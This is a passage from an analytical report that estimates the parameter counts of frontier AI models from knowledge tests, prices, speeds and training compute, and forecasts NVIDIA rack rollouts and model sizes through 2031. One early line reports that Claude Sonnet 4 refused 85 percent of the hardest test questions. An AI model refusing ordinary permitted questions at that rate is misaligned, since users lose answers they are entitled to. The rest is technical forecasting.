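- **Refusals.** A model that declines to answer scores as if it did not know. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15 percent for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The revised estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is only 0.24 trillion, about a quarter of the estimate for Opus 4.5, and Li treats such figures as lower bounds.
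- **Reasoning.** V4-Pro scored 17.3 points higher when it reasoned before answering. On the revised line, that gain is worth a twelvefold increase in size, for a model whose size did not change.

Some of Li's findings held up in every check that Sturgeon and Chan ran. Among open models, factual recall rises steadily with the logarithm of size. Total parameters predict it better than active ones, so an MoE model with 600 billion total parameters recalls about as much as a dense model of that size. Newer models recall no more than older ones of the same size, so a line fitted to old models still applies to new ones. The method can therefore suggest the order of magnitude of a model's total parameter count, which is the quantity that a training budget determines least well.

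The next table compares Li's revised estimates with Musk's figures, using the Claude versions that were current around April 2026.

| Model | Musk | Li's revised estimate | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.5T | 0.69T | 0.22T to 2.2T |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1T | 0.77T | 0.24T to 2.5T |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5T | 1.6T | 0.50T to 5.1T |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5T | 0.74T | 0.23T to 2.4T |

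The two agree on Grok, where Musk's figure is most reliable, but agreement is easy when the interval spans a factor of ten. They disagree on Opus, but refusals lower the Opus estimates, so the disagreement is weak evidence against Musk's figure of 5 trillion.

### Estimating size from price and speed

A larger model costs more to run, so analysts also infer size from the price of its output and how fast it generates text. In the simplest version, price is proportional to total parameters. The baseline in the table is Kimi K2.6 (1 trillion parameters, $4 per million output tokens).

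| Model | Price per million output tokens | Total implied by price | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $15 | 3.8T | 2.8T |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $10 | 2.5T | 2.8T |
| GPT-5.5 | about $30 | 7.5T | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | 12.5T | none |
| GPT-4.5 | $150 | 37.5T | none |

The rule's estimates for Moonshot's own models are within about a third of their true sizes. For GPT-4.5, its estimate is about five times the size that a plausible training budget would justify.

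Profit margins are the obvious confounder, since a developer with a better model can charge more. Moonshot cut its price by a third between K3 and K3.1 Pro without changing the number of parameters. Hardware is another confounder, since GPT-4.5 came out before OpenAI had many Blackwell racks to run it on. Li's paper lists others, including the number of users served at once and the number format of the weights, and puts the uncertainty of the approach at a factor of 2 or more.

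Speed is also an unreliable guide to size, since Moonshot sells K3.1 Pro Highspeed, which has the same abilities as K3.1 Pro and writes two to three times as fast. Speed can still set an upper limit. Under the serving assumptions used earlier, with Epoch AI's fitted efficiency, a GB200 rack that read no cache could match GPT-5.5's 30 to 35 tokens per second with a model of about 30 trillion parameters in NVFP4. This limit excludes none of the estimates of GPT-5.5's size.

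### GPT-6 Astra, worked through

OpenAI has disclosed more about the hardware behind GPT-6 Astra than it has for most of its models. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes a post by Huang that the model trained on "~100K+ NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVLink72". OpenAI gave the number as more than 100,000 GPUs, or about 1,400 racks, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Some readers took Huang's post to mean 100,000 racks, which would hold 7.2 million GPUs and draw about 12 gigawatts. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* makes this mistake in its text, though not in its headline.

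Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the length of training at 90 to 120 days but gives no source. OpenAI has not published the model's size. What follows is our own arithmetic:

1. At a peak of 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in FP8, 100,000 GPUs running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40 percent utilization deliver about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.
2. Dividing by 6 × 120 and taking the square root gives about 1.5 trillion active parameters.
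3. At 8x sparsity, the model has about 12 trillion total parameters and trains on about 180 trillion tokens.

NVIDIA's published speeds for MoE models do not support 40 percent, so the table repeats the calculation with the measured figures and 90 percent goodput.

| Assumptions for 100,000 GPUs | Pretraining budget (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% utilization, 90 days, 8x | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.5T | 12T |
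| 28% utilization, 90 days, 8x | 9.8 × 10^26 | 1.2T | 9.3T |
| 20% utilization, 90 days, 8x | 7.0 × 10^26 | 1.0T | 7.9T |
| 20% utilization, 45 days, 8x | 3.5 × 10^26 | 0.7T | 5.6T |
| 20% utilization, 90 days, 30x | 7.0 × 10^26 | 0.7T | 21T |

The 45-day row covers the possibility that OpenAI spent half of the run on RL and other later stages. Neither Huang nor OpenAI separated these from pretraining, and PC Gamer notes that a large part of the effort apparently went into safety and alignment.

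Two GB200 racks could serve any of these models at 80 tokens per second, since the largest is below their bound of 27 trillion parameters. Price does not narrow the range either. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists a price of $50 per million output tokens, more than ten times the estimated cost of running the 10-trillion-parameter example on a GB200 rack.

If OpenAI trains on more tokens per parameter than the formula recommends, as Moonshot and NVIDIA did, the estimate in the middle row falls from 7.9 trillion parameters to about 5 trillion. A range of 5 to 12 trillion seems reasonable, with higher values possible if the model is much sparser than 8x. The rumored 10 trillion is within this range, but it is weak evidence for the estimate, because whoever started the rumor could have done the same calculation.

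The same arithmetic helps to choose among the estimates for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI trained on GB200 systems at the same Texas site, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Astra as the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, so GPT-5.5 used no more than that. At 8x sparsity, 20 percent utilization and 90 days, the three estimates imply very different clusters:

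- 9.7 trillion parameters would take about 150,000 GPUs, more than Brockman's remark allows.
- 4.7 trillion would take about 36,000.
- 1.5 trillion would take about 3,600, or 50 racks, which is very little for a flagship model from OpenAI.

The middle estimate fits best, though OpenAI could have built a 1.5-trillion-parameter model and trained it on far more tokens than the formula recommends. Astra's price, about 1.7 times that of GPT-5.5, gives a loose cross-check. If OpenAI's margins and hardware were the same for both models and GPT-5.5 had 4.7 trillion parameters, Astra would have about 8 trillion.

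### Omdia's finding of slow growth

The research firm Omdia found that the largest models have grown only about 5 percent a year since 2021. This seems to contradict an estimate of 5 to 12 trillion parameters for a 2026 model, but whether it does depends on what the count includes.

Growth of 5 percent a year adds up to about 28 percent over five years. If the count started from GPT-3, OpenAI's dense model with 175 billion parameters, it would reach only about 0.22 trillion in 2026, fewer than DeepSeek-V3 has. It must therefore start from a much larger model, probably one of the sparse research models of that time, such as Google's Switch Transformer, which had about 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021. Growth of 5 percent a year from there gives 2.0 trillion in 2026.

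Switch Transformer is a poor starting point for measuring how much the models people use have grown. It was a research project that sent each token to a single expert in each layer, so it could have many parameters while doing little arithmetic per token. It has about as many total parameters as V4-Pro, a commercial model from five years later.

The growth rate depends just as much on which model ends the series. A list of published sizes leaves out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which are the most likely to be the largest. If Astra has 8 trillion parameters, model size has grown about 33 percent a year since Switch Transformer.

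For published models, Omdia's figure is roughly right up to the spring of 2026, when the largest open model was still no bigger than Switch Transformer. Serving limits on 8-chip servers and the small budgets of developers that publish model sizes could each explain this plateau. Kimi K3 ended the plateau in July, and including it raises the growth rate since 2021 from zero to about 11 percent a year.

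## Estimating when the racks turn into frontier models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two and a half years after NVIDIA announced the racks that trained it. A forecaster has to know what took up that time to predict when the next large model will be released, because some of the delays were specific to Blackwell and others will probably recur.

### Thirty months from announcement to Astra

| Step | Date | Lag | Main cause of the lag |
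|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA announces the GB200 NVL72 | March 2024 | | |
| First racks reach customers | around the end of 2024 | 9 months | rack design |
| Manufacturers ship in volume | end of March 2025 | 3 months | overheating, leaks, faulty links |
| First 50,000 GPUs running at Abilene | late September 2025 | 6 months | construction and installation |
| 100,000 GPUs running at Abilene | late December 2025 | 3 months | construction |
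| GPT-5.5, trained on GB200s, is on sale | by May 2026 | up to 8 months after the first 50,000 | training and testing |
| GPT-6 Astra, trained on more than 100,000 GPUs | September 2026 | 8 months after the first 100,000 | training and testing |

The rack caused the early delays. SemiAnalysis noted that most data centers allowed only 12 to 20 kilowatts per rack, a small fraction of what this one draws, and listed problems with power delivery, overheating and the supply of water-cooling parts. NVIDIA then had its suppliers change the design several times because the GPUs overheated when 72 of them ran together, according to a report in The Information relayed by Data Center Dynamics. Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Resolves Technical Issues with Blackwell Rack, Ramps Up Shipments* reports that major customers postponed or cancelled orders in January 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production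 ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*, citing the Financial Times, also reports leaks in the cooling system and software bugs.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that many cloud companies reportedly could not use their GB200 racks for months in early 2025, even after receiving them. Epoch AI knows of no comparable problem with GB300, for which NVIDIA kept the GB200's circuit board instead of using a new one that suppliers had struggled to install. But GB300 was due in the third quarter of 2025, and the first 110,000-GPU GB300 cluster for which Epoch AI gives a date started running in April 2026, six to nine months later. GB200 took about as long to go from volume shipments to its first large clusters. Better racks apparently did not shorten this step, so a forecaster should expect a similar delay with future racks.

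Much of the delay comes from the buildings. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, crews began clearing land in May 2024 and the first building was fully running 16 months later, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), which dates each phase from satellite images and company statements. Oracle, which owns the chips, began delivering racks in June 2025, three months before work inside the building was due to finish. An existing 200-megawatt substation could supply the first two buildings. A larger 1-gigawatt substation was still unfinished in January 2026, and the third and fourth buildings started running around May.

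SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, went faster at Colossus 2 in Memphis. It had 110,000 GB200s running less than eight months after land clearing began, because it used an existing building and installed gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi. It took half as long as OpenAI with the same racks, which is the best evidence that construction and electricity determined how long Abilene took.

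### The two largest Blackwell sites

| Site and date | GPUs running | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, September 2025 | about 50,000 | 103 MW |
| Abilene, December 2025 | about 100,000 | 206 MW |
| Abilene, May 2026 | about 200,000 | 412 MW |
| Abilene, September 2026 | about 300,000 | 618 MW |
| Abilene, November 2026 | about 400,000 | 824 MW |
| Colossus 2, October 2025 | 110,000 | 239 MW |
| Colossus 2, April 2026 | 220,000 | 490 MW |
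| Colossus 2, June 2026 | at least 440,000 | 946 MW |

IT power is the capacity for computing equipment, excluding cooling. The last Abilene row is an estimate, because Oracle gave no date for the final two buildings.

Early plans for Abilene called for far fewer GPUs than the site now has. Data Center Dynamics relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI and Oracle would install 64,000 GB200s there by the end of 2026. Even if each GB200 in that figure was a module with two GPUs, the site now has about three times as many GPUs as reported.

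Some accounts say Colossus 2 has 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), lists 110,000 GB200s, then 110,000 GB300s, then "at least 220,000 additional GB300 processors". That makes at least 330,000 GB300s and a total of at least 440,000 GPUs. The phases in the filing do not support Cleanview's figure of roughly 550,000 GPUs, although SpaceX is still expanding the site.

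A site's GPU count also overstates how many GPUs one developer can use. SpaceX rents part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic and has agreed to rent Google 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. According to SpaceX's filing, which Willison (2026) quotes, Grok 5 was training at the same site in May.

### Why serving takes more racks than training

Training is a single job of a known length, so once the Astra run ended, OpenAI could use the run's 1,400 or so racks for something else. Serving has no end date, and it takes more racks as the number of people using the model at peak times grows.

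A GB200 rack can hold about 290 of the example model's conversations at 128,000 tokens each. OpenAI has around a billion users. If one in a thousand of them had a long-running agent working at the same time, OpenAI would need about 3,400 racks, or 250,000 GPUs, not counting the chips that process prompts. At one in a hundred, it would need 2.5 million GPUs.

These numbers can be compared with the fleet of OpenAI, the only frontier lab that has disclosed its capacity over time. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the power into chips by assuming that OpenAI bought the same mix that NVIDIA sold each year, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. It counts the chips in H100 equivalents (H100e) based on peak FP8 speed, so a GB200 GPU counts as about 2.5.

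| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90 percent interval, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38M | 1.74M | 1.25M to 2.19M |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42M | 1.58M | 1.01M to 2.55M |
| Anthropic | 0.21M | 1.19M | 0.84M to 1.72M |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25M | 1.00M | 0.61M to 1.64M |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20M | 0.62M | 0.55M to 0.70M |

The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Those for Google and Meta are the least reliable, since neither company says how much of its computing goes to its AI lab. The OpenAI figure is more reliable because Epoch AI checked it against the company's reported cloud spending, which gave 1.64 million.

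H100 equivalents are a poor measure of how widely a developer can offer a large model, because they count Hopper chips in full. According to Epoch AI's chip mix, OpenAI had about 1.5 Hopper GPUs for every Blackwell GPU at the end of 2025. That implies roughly 430,000 Blackwell GPUs, which would fill 6,000 racks, though some were probably in 8-chip servers. If half of the racks served users, they could hold at most 870,000 long conversations with the example model, with no racks left to serve anything else.

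In testimony, Brockman put OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion, about three times as much as in 2025. Because newer chips do more per dollar, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecasts that the leading labs' capacity will grow about fourfold. If OpenAI adds only Blackwell racks, it would end 2026 with about 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs, half of which could hold 5 million long conversations.

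Wide service therefore became possible at some point in 2026, which is consistent with OpenAI's release of Astra. The company opened the model to a few organizations on September 3 and promised it to all paying ChatGPT subscribers within days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Infobae reported that subscribers had trouble getting access at first and that chief executive Sam Altman apologized for the launch. The staged release doesn't clearly show a hardware shortage, because OpenAI was also limiting Astra's hacking abilities to trusted testers.

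### How a developer divides its compute

OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 compute budget on research and development and half on running models for users. In 2024, research and development took a larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training in 2025.

The final training run of a flagship model uses a small part of a lab's compute for the year. One hundred thousand GB200s are about 250,000 H100e, or 15 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's fleet grows fourfold over 2026, a 90-day run on that many GPUs would use about 2 percent of the year's capacity. Pope's guess that compute is split equally among pretraining, RL and serving can be right only if pretraining includes all the trial runs and experiments that precede the final run.

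So OpenAI had enough total compute to train a larger model in early 2026. It was more likely limited by the size of its largest single site, since Abilene had only about 100,000 GPUs until May. Training dates should therefore depend on the size of the largest site, and serving dates on the number of racks in the whole fleet.

### Whether chip access explains who went large first

Google and Anthropic did not have to wait for NVL72 racks. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 0.9 million H100e of TPUs at the end of 2024, more than twice OpenAI's fleet at the time. Anthropic's main site, built by Amazon in New Carlisle, Indiana, reached about 450,000 Trainium 2 chips, or 300,000 H100e, in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's list of data centers. It had about 700,000 of these chips by the end of the year, when Trainium accounted for about half of Anthropic's power capacity.

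If large scale-up domains set the date of large models, Google should have been first, Anthropic next, and OpenAI and SpaceXAI last.

| Developer | Large-domain chips in quantity | Flagship that followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | by the end of 2024 | Gemini 3, November 2025 | 11 months or more |
| Anthropic | June 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI | September to December 2025 | GPT-5.5, by May 2026 | 5 to 8 months |
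| SpaceXAI | October 2025 | Grok 5, still training in May 2026 | more than 7 months |

The order in the table fits, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody outside these companies knows the models' sizes, and a company that releases a new flagship every few months will always have one that follows its new chips. Musk put Claude Opus at 5 trillion parameters, and Li put GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion. Both figures are shaky, but if they were right and Musk's also held for Opus 4.5, Anthropic would have reached that size about half a year before OpenAI.

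Two cases count against a strict version of the account. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, probably a very large model, before it had many racks, so the lack of them may have limited the model's use but did not prevent its training. SpaceXAI had 110,000 GB200s two months before OpenAI had 100,000 at Abilene, and it had far fewer users to serve, but according to Musk its current model in April 2026 had only 0.5 trillion parameters.

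OpenAI's dates are also less certain than Abilene's construction record suggests. Epoch AI lists OpenAI and Microsoft as joint users of a Microsoft site in Atlanta that reached 370,000 H100e in October 2025, nearly three times Abilene's capacity at the time. If OpenAI had much of that capacity, its wait for racks ended earlier than the Abilene record implies.

The differences between companies have since narrowed. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs, and part of Colossus 2. A forecaster could date a 2025 model partly from the chips its developer had, but this will be less useful for 2027 models.

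### The 400,000 GPUs that come next

In the post that gave the size of Astra's cluster, Huang also wrote that 400,000 GPUs were coming online next. Infobae took this to mean a single training run four times the size of Astra's, which Huang did not say. 박 (2026), in *젠슨 황 "GPU 40만개 추가 가동"…AI 인프라 더 커진다*, notes that Huang gave no purpose or date for the GPUs and did not say whether they were for Astra.

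The number does match the finished Abilene site, which has eight buildings with about 50,000 GPUs each. Infobae estimates that 400,000 GPUs, in 5,556 racks at 140 kilowatts each plus cooling, would draw 1.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) gives the same total for Abilene. If Huang meant the whole site, the 400,000 GPUs include the 100,000 that trained Astra.

Epoch AI puts Abilene's peak at 2.02 × 10^21 FP8 operations per second. Running for 90 days at 40 percent utilization, as in the first version of the Astra estimate, the site would deliver

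2.02 × 10^21 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

That is four times the Astra budget, so it justifies a model twice as large. The table also gives the result at the utilization that NVIDIA's published MoE speeds support, with 90 percent goodput. All rows assume 8x sparsity and 120 tokens per active parameter.

| Assumptions for 400,000 GPUs | Budget (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens |
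|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% utilization, 90 days | 6.3 × 10^27 | 3.0T | 24T | 350T |
| 28% utilization, 90 days | 4.0 × 10^27 | 2.3T | 19T | 280T |
| 20% utilization, 90 days | 2.8 × 10^27 | 2.0T | 16T | 240T |
| 20% utilization, 45 days | 1.4 × 10^27 | 1.4T | 11T | 170T |

Three of the four rows need more than the 200 trillion unique tokens assumed earlier, so OpenAI would have to repeat data or enlarge the model. A model of 24 trillion parameters would also be awkward to serve, because a pair of GB200 racks could run it at only about 25 tokens per second at Epoch AI's fitted efficiency and would hold fewer conversations than two racks running the 10-trillion example.

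Astra's training run must have started on the first two Abilene buildings, because a run of 90 to 120 days that waited for the third and fourth would have ended in late August at the earliest, less than two weeks before the release. OpenAI released Astra 253 days after the second building started running. If a model trained on the full site takes equally long after November 1, 2026, when Epoch AI estimates that the last buildings came online, OpenAI would release it in mid-July 2027.

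OpenAI could be quicker. Six buildings were ready by September 10, and a run that started on those 300,000 GPUs would, at the same pace, lead to a release in May 2027. Astra's interval also included extra safety testing, which OpenAI added after finding that the model might reach its "critical" threshold for hacking ability, according to Axios. The next model may need as much testing or more.

A later date or a smaller run is at least as plausible. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a developer doesn't necessarily give a whole site to one run. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier training, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025, for a model it never released, used 32,000. OpenAI could commit Abilene to one run, since the site would be about 15 percent of its fleet at the end of 2026, the same share that Astra's cluster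 was a year earlier. But OpenAI also has a growing number of users who could use those racks.

Mid-2027 is therefore a reasonable central estimate for a model trained on about 6 × 10^27 FLOP or, at measured speeds, about half that. It could come as early as spring, and a delay into late 2027 would not be surprising. This pace would be close to trend. When Epoch AI launched its data center hub in late 2025, it projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e, and 400,000 Blackwell GPUs in early 2027 are about 1 million H100e.

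The step after that may be slower for OpenAI. Its next big site, in Shackelford County, 20 kilometers from Abilene, had no computing power online in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026). Epoch AI does not expect the full site until late 2028.

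## Projecting model size after Blackwell

Some analysts argue that the jump from 8 chips to 72 can happen only once. At 80 tokens per second, the largest model that Hopper servers could run was less than a third of the size that a 2024 training budget justified, while the largest that Blackwell racks can run is about twice the size that a 2026 budget justifies at 8x sparsity. Once the hardware can run a model of the size the budget justifies, a larger scale-up domain adds room the developer doesn't need, and model size goes back to growing with the training budget.

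The specifications of NVIDIA's next rack support this view. Going from an H100 server to a Blackwell rack raised the bandwidth ceiling at that speed 21-fold, to 43 trillion parameters, but that rack raises it only 2.4-fold, to 104 trillion.

Whether Blackwell is "sufficient" depends on what the developer builds, and three choices could use up the spare room:

- **Sparsity.** At 30x, the 2026 budget justifies 28 trillion parameters, slightly more than two GB200 racks can run at that speed.
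- **Context.** The 10-trillion-parameter example needs about 220 gigabytes of KV cache for a conversation of a million tokens. A GB200 rack has room for only about 40 of these.
- **Budget.** Later training budgets will justify larger models than the 2026 budget does.

### Vera Rubin: faster memory in the same size of rack

NVIDIA began production shipments of the next rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, in the quarter that ended in October 2026. It has as many GPU packages and as much HBM as a GB300 rack. The Rubin figures below come from NVIDIA's specification.

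| | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU packages | 72 | 72 | 1x |
| HBM installed | 20.7 TB | 20.7 TB | 1x |
| HBM bandwidth per GPU | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 2.4x |
| NVLink per GPU, one direction | 0.9 TB/s | 1.5 TB/s | 1.7x |
| FP8 speed per GPU | 5 PFLOP/s | 17.5 PFLOP/s | 3.5x |
| FP4 speed per GPU, for training | 15 PFLOP/s | 35 PFLOP/s | 2.3x |
| Time to read all HBM | 36 ms | 15 ms | 0.4x |

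Older articles give higher bandwidth figures. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reports that in early September NVIDIA lowered the listed memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second and two-way NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 to 3, without announcing the change. Some NVIDIA pages still list the old numbers.

Faster memory raises the serving bound because a request can pass through more racks in the time allowed. By the serving formula, a pass through N Rubin racks takes (N + 1) × 7.5 milliseconds, so four racks, which can run 83 trillion parameters in NVFP4, take exactly the 37.5 milliseconds allowed at 80 tokens per second. At the original 22 terabytes per second, the same pass would have taken 33 milliseconds, so the cut in memory speed removed the margin without changing the bound. Slightly slower memory would lower the limit to three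 racks and 62 trillion parameters.

Domain size still matters with Rubin. The eight-chip server now has 2 terabytes of HBM and 130 terabytes per second of bandwidth, so at most three servers can meet the time limit. Together they can run a model with 6 trillion parameters, a fourteenth of the limit for racks with nearly the same chips.

Rubin helps more with a model that already fits. At Epoch AI's fitted efficiency, a Rubin rack with its memory full would run the 10-trillion-parameter example at about 55 tokens per second per user, compared with 25 on a GB300 rack. It would serve about the same number of long conversations.

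The training gains are smaller than the peak speeds suggest. In the November 2026 round of MLPerf, NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target quality in 4.14 minutes on 1,024 Rubin GPUs, about half the time it took on the same number of GB300s. On the other six tests, Rubin was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast per GPU, with a gain of 1.4 times on a reinforcement learning test that used a 397-billion-parameter model.

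Slow growth in link speed may be part of the reason. Rubin's FP8 speed is 3.5 times Blackwell's, but its NVLink speed is only 1.7 times as high, so expert traffic takes about twice as long relative to arithmetic. With Qwen3-235B's narrow experts, the ratio of traffic time to arithmetic time at peak speed would rise from 1.8 to 3.8. These were also Rubin's first MLPerf entries, and Blackwell's early training results improved a good deal with better software.

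Rubin should enter use faster than Blackwell did. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), NVIDIA says its largest cloud customers put the new racks into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. Even at Blackwell's pace, the first models trained on large Rubin clusters would appear around the start of 2028. Rubin racks could serve models trained on Blackwell well before then.

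### How size grows once data runs short

The compute-optimal formula needs one change for budgets above about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, where an 8x model runs out of new data. Suppose the developer again splits the shortfall evenly between repeating data and enlarging the model. With a budget B, r tokens per active parameter and D unique tokens:

1. With unlimited data, the model would have √(B ÷ 6r) active parameters and need r times as many tokens.
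2. Dividing that number of tokens by D gives the shortfall, s.
3. The developer multiplies the active parameters by √s and passes over the data √s times.

Together these steps give

active parameters = (B ÷ 6r)^(3/4) × √(r ÷ D).

Model size now grows with the budget to the power 3/4 instead of 1/2. Doubling the budget makes the model 1.7 times as large, compared with 1.4 times when data is plentiful.

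This gives the budget above which each rack is too small for an 8x model. The budget is about 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP for GB300, 5 × 10^27 for GB200, and 2.3 × 10^28 for Rubin, or roughly 3, 4 and 18 times the 2026 budget. The one-time-jump argument therefore holds for models released in 2026, but it could fail for the largest models of 2027 if their developers had only Blackwell racks to run them on.

### Projections to 2031

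The next table extends the method to 2031, using NVIDIA's road map as it stood before the summer of 2026. It assumes 90 days of pretraining at 40 percent of peak FP8 speed, 200 trillion unique tokens and an even split of any shortfall. The power column is a guess at how much of its computing a leading developer could give to one run, assuming it has 10 gigawatts in total at the end of 2027 and 40 at the end of 2030.

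| Model year | Power and chips for pretraining | Budget (FLOP) | Sparsity | Passes over the data | Active | Total | Serving bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 GW, Blackwell | 6 × 10^27 | 8x | 1.3 | 3.8T | 30T | 83T (Rubin) |
| 2028 | 3 GW, Blackwell | 2 × 10^28 | 30x | 2.1 | 7.9T | 240T | 442T (Kyber) |
| 2029 | 5 GW, Rubin | 8 × 10^28 | 30x | 3.0 | 22T | 670T | 1,700T (Feynman) |
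| 2030 | 7 GW, Rubin | 1 × 10^29 | 30x | 3.2 | 26T | 790T | 2,900T (Feynman) |
| 2031 | 11 GW, Feynman | 2.2 × 10^29 | 30x | 3.9 | 48T | 1,400T | 2,900T (Feynman) |

Kyber is NVIDIA's planned rack with 144 packages of Rubin Ultra, a larger version of the Rubin chip. Feynman is the generation after Rubin.

The 2027 row is the most reliable, because its budget matches OpenAI's finished site at Abilene. The 2031 total of 1.4 quadrillion parameters depends on a long chain of guesses about power, chips and data. The Feynman bounds assume that NVIDIA links eight Kyber racks into one domain, but NVIDIA has not published the memory or layout of such a system. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia durmuyor* reports that Feynman should enter volume production in the second half of 2028 with a 1.6-nanometer process, stacked chips and custom HBM. It also reports that neither NVIDIA nor its manufacturer TSMC has confirmed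 the production details.

The totals also depend on utilization. At NVIDIA's published speeds for MoE models and with 90 percent goodput, each budget would be less than half as large. The 2027 model would shrink to about 17 trillion parameters and the 2031 model to about 800 trillion.

### What happened to Kyber

The 2028 row assumes that developers can buy Kyber racks in quantity by then. NVIDIA had planned the racks for 2027, but SemiAnalysis reported on 6 July 2026 that they will not be available until 2028 (relayed in James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*).

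SemiAnalysis blamed the midplane, the circuit board that connects the GPUs to the switches. Blackwell racks use cartridges of copper cable instead. Lockwood, who has examined the Kyber hardware, describes a copper midplane whose GPU-facing side has 72 connector housings with about 152 pins each, or nearly 11,000 pins in total.

The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* describes NVIDIA's fallback, the NVL72x2, which would have joined two racks of the current design. According to SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA cancelled it after cloud companies objected to its awkward layout and the work of operating it. SemiAnalysis also expects NVIDIA to delay the NVL576, which links eight racks by optical cable, or to build it only in small numbers. If all of this is right, NVIDIA has no proven way to connect more than 72 Rubin Ultra packages.

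NVIDIA disputed the report in general terms. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that the company denied the rumor and that suppliers in Taiwan expected no change to its chip road map. A week later NVIDIA said "our roadmap is intact", but *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) points out that the company did not address the Kyber date. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Jensen Huang left in November, said the road map was "on track", again without giving a date for Kyber.

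On 16 November NVIDIA announced Rubin HPC, a chip for scientific computing due in 2028. It will use NVLink 7, which NVIDIA has previously described as a way to connect more GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026). The timing fits larger domains arriving in 2028 but does not prove that Kyber slipped. The evidence for the delay comes from a single firm, but that firm has good contacts among suppliers and NVIDIA has not named a 2027 date in five months, so 2028 is the better date to plan on.

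Even then, Kyber may hold less than NVIDIA first announced. HBM is scarce and expensive, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* relays a report by The Information that NVIDIA was testing Rubin Ultra with 192 or 256 gigabytes instead of the 1 terabyte it had shown earlier in the year. Some versions had fewer memory stacks or used the older HBM4 instead of HBM4E. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported a move from 12-layer to 8-layer stacks.

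The effect on model size depends on which part NVIDIA cuts. Removing layers from a stack leaves its bandwidth unchanged, so each rack holds less but can read all of it sooner, and the operator can pipeline through more racks. Removing whole stacks reduces both capacity and bandwidth. The table applies the serving bound to three possible versions, assuming 3.6 terabytes per second for each HBM4E stack and 2.4 for each HBM4 stack, the rate Rubin reaches.

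| Rubin Ultra memory | HBM per package | HBM per Kyber rack | Racks at 80 tokens/s | NVFP4 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 stacks of 12 layers, HBM4E | 768 GB | 111 TB | 4 | 442T |
| 16 stacks of 8 layers, HBM4 | 384 GB | 55 TB | 6 | 332T |
| 8 stacks of 8 layers, HBM4 | 192 GB | 28 TB | 6 | 166T |

Halving the memory per package in the second row lowers the bound by only a quarter, but each pipeline then needs 50 percent more racks. In the third row, a 72-package rack of Rubin Ultra would have a bound of 83 trillion, the same as ordinary Rubin.

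Larger racks may not make memory cheaper either. *Серверная ИИ-стойка Nvidia Стойка Kyber NVL144 будет иметь 340 ТБ памяти* (2026) gives a Bank of America estimate of $41.6 million for a Kyber rack with 124 terabytes of HBM. The estimate predates the report of thinner stacks. It works out to about 3 terabytes per million dollars, slightly less than the 3.4 for a GB200 rack at SemiAnalysis' cost estimate.

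### A 2028 model without Kyber

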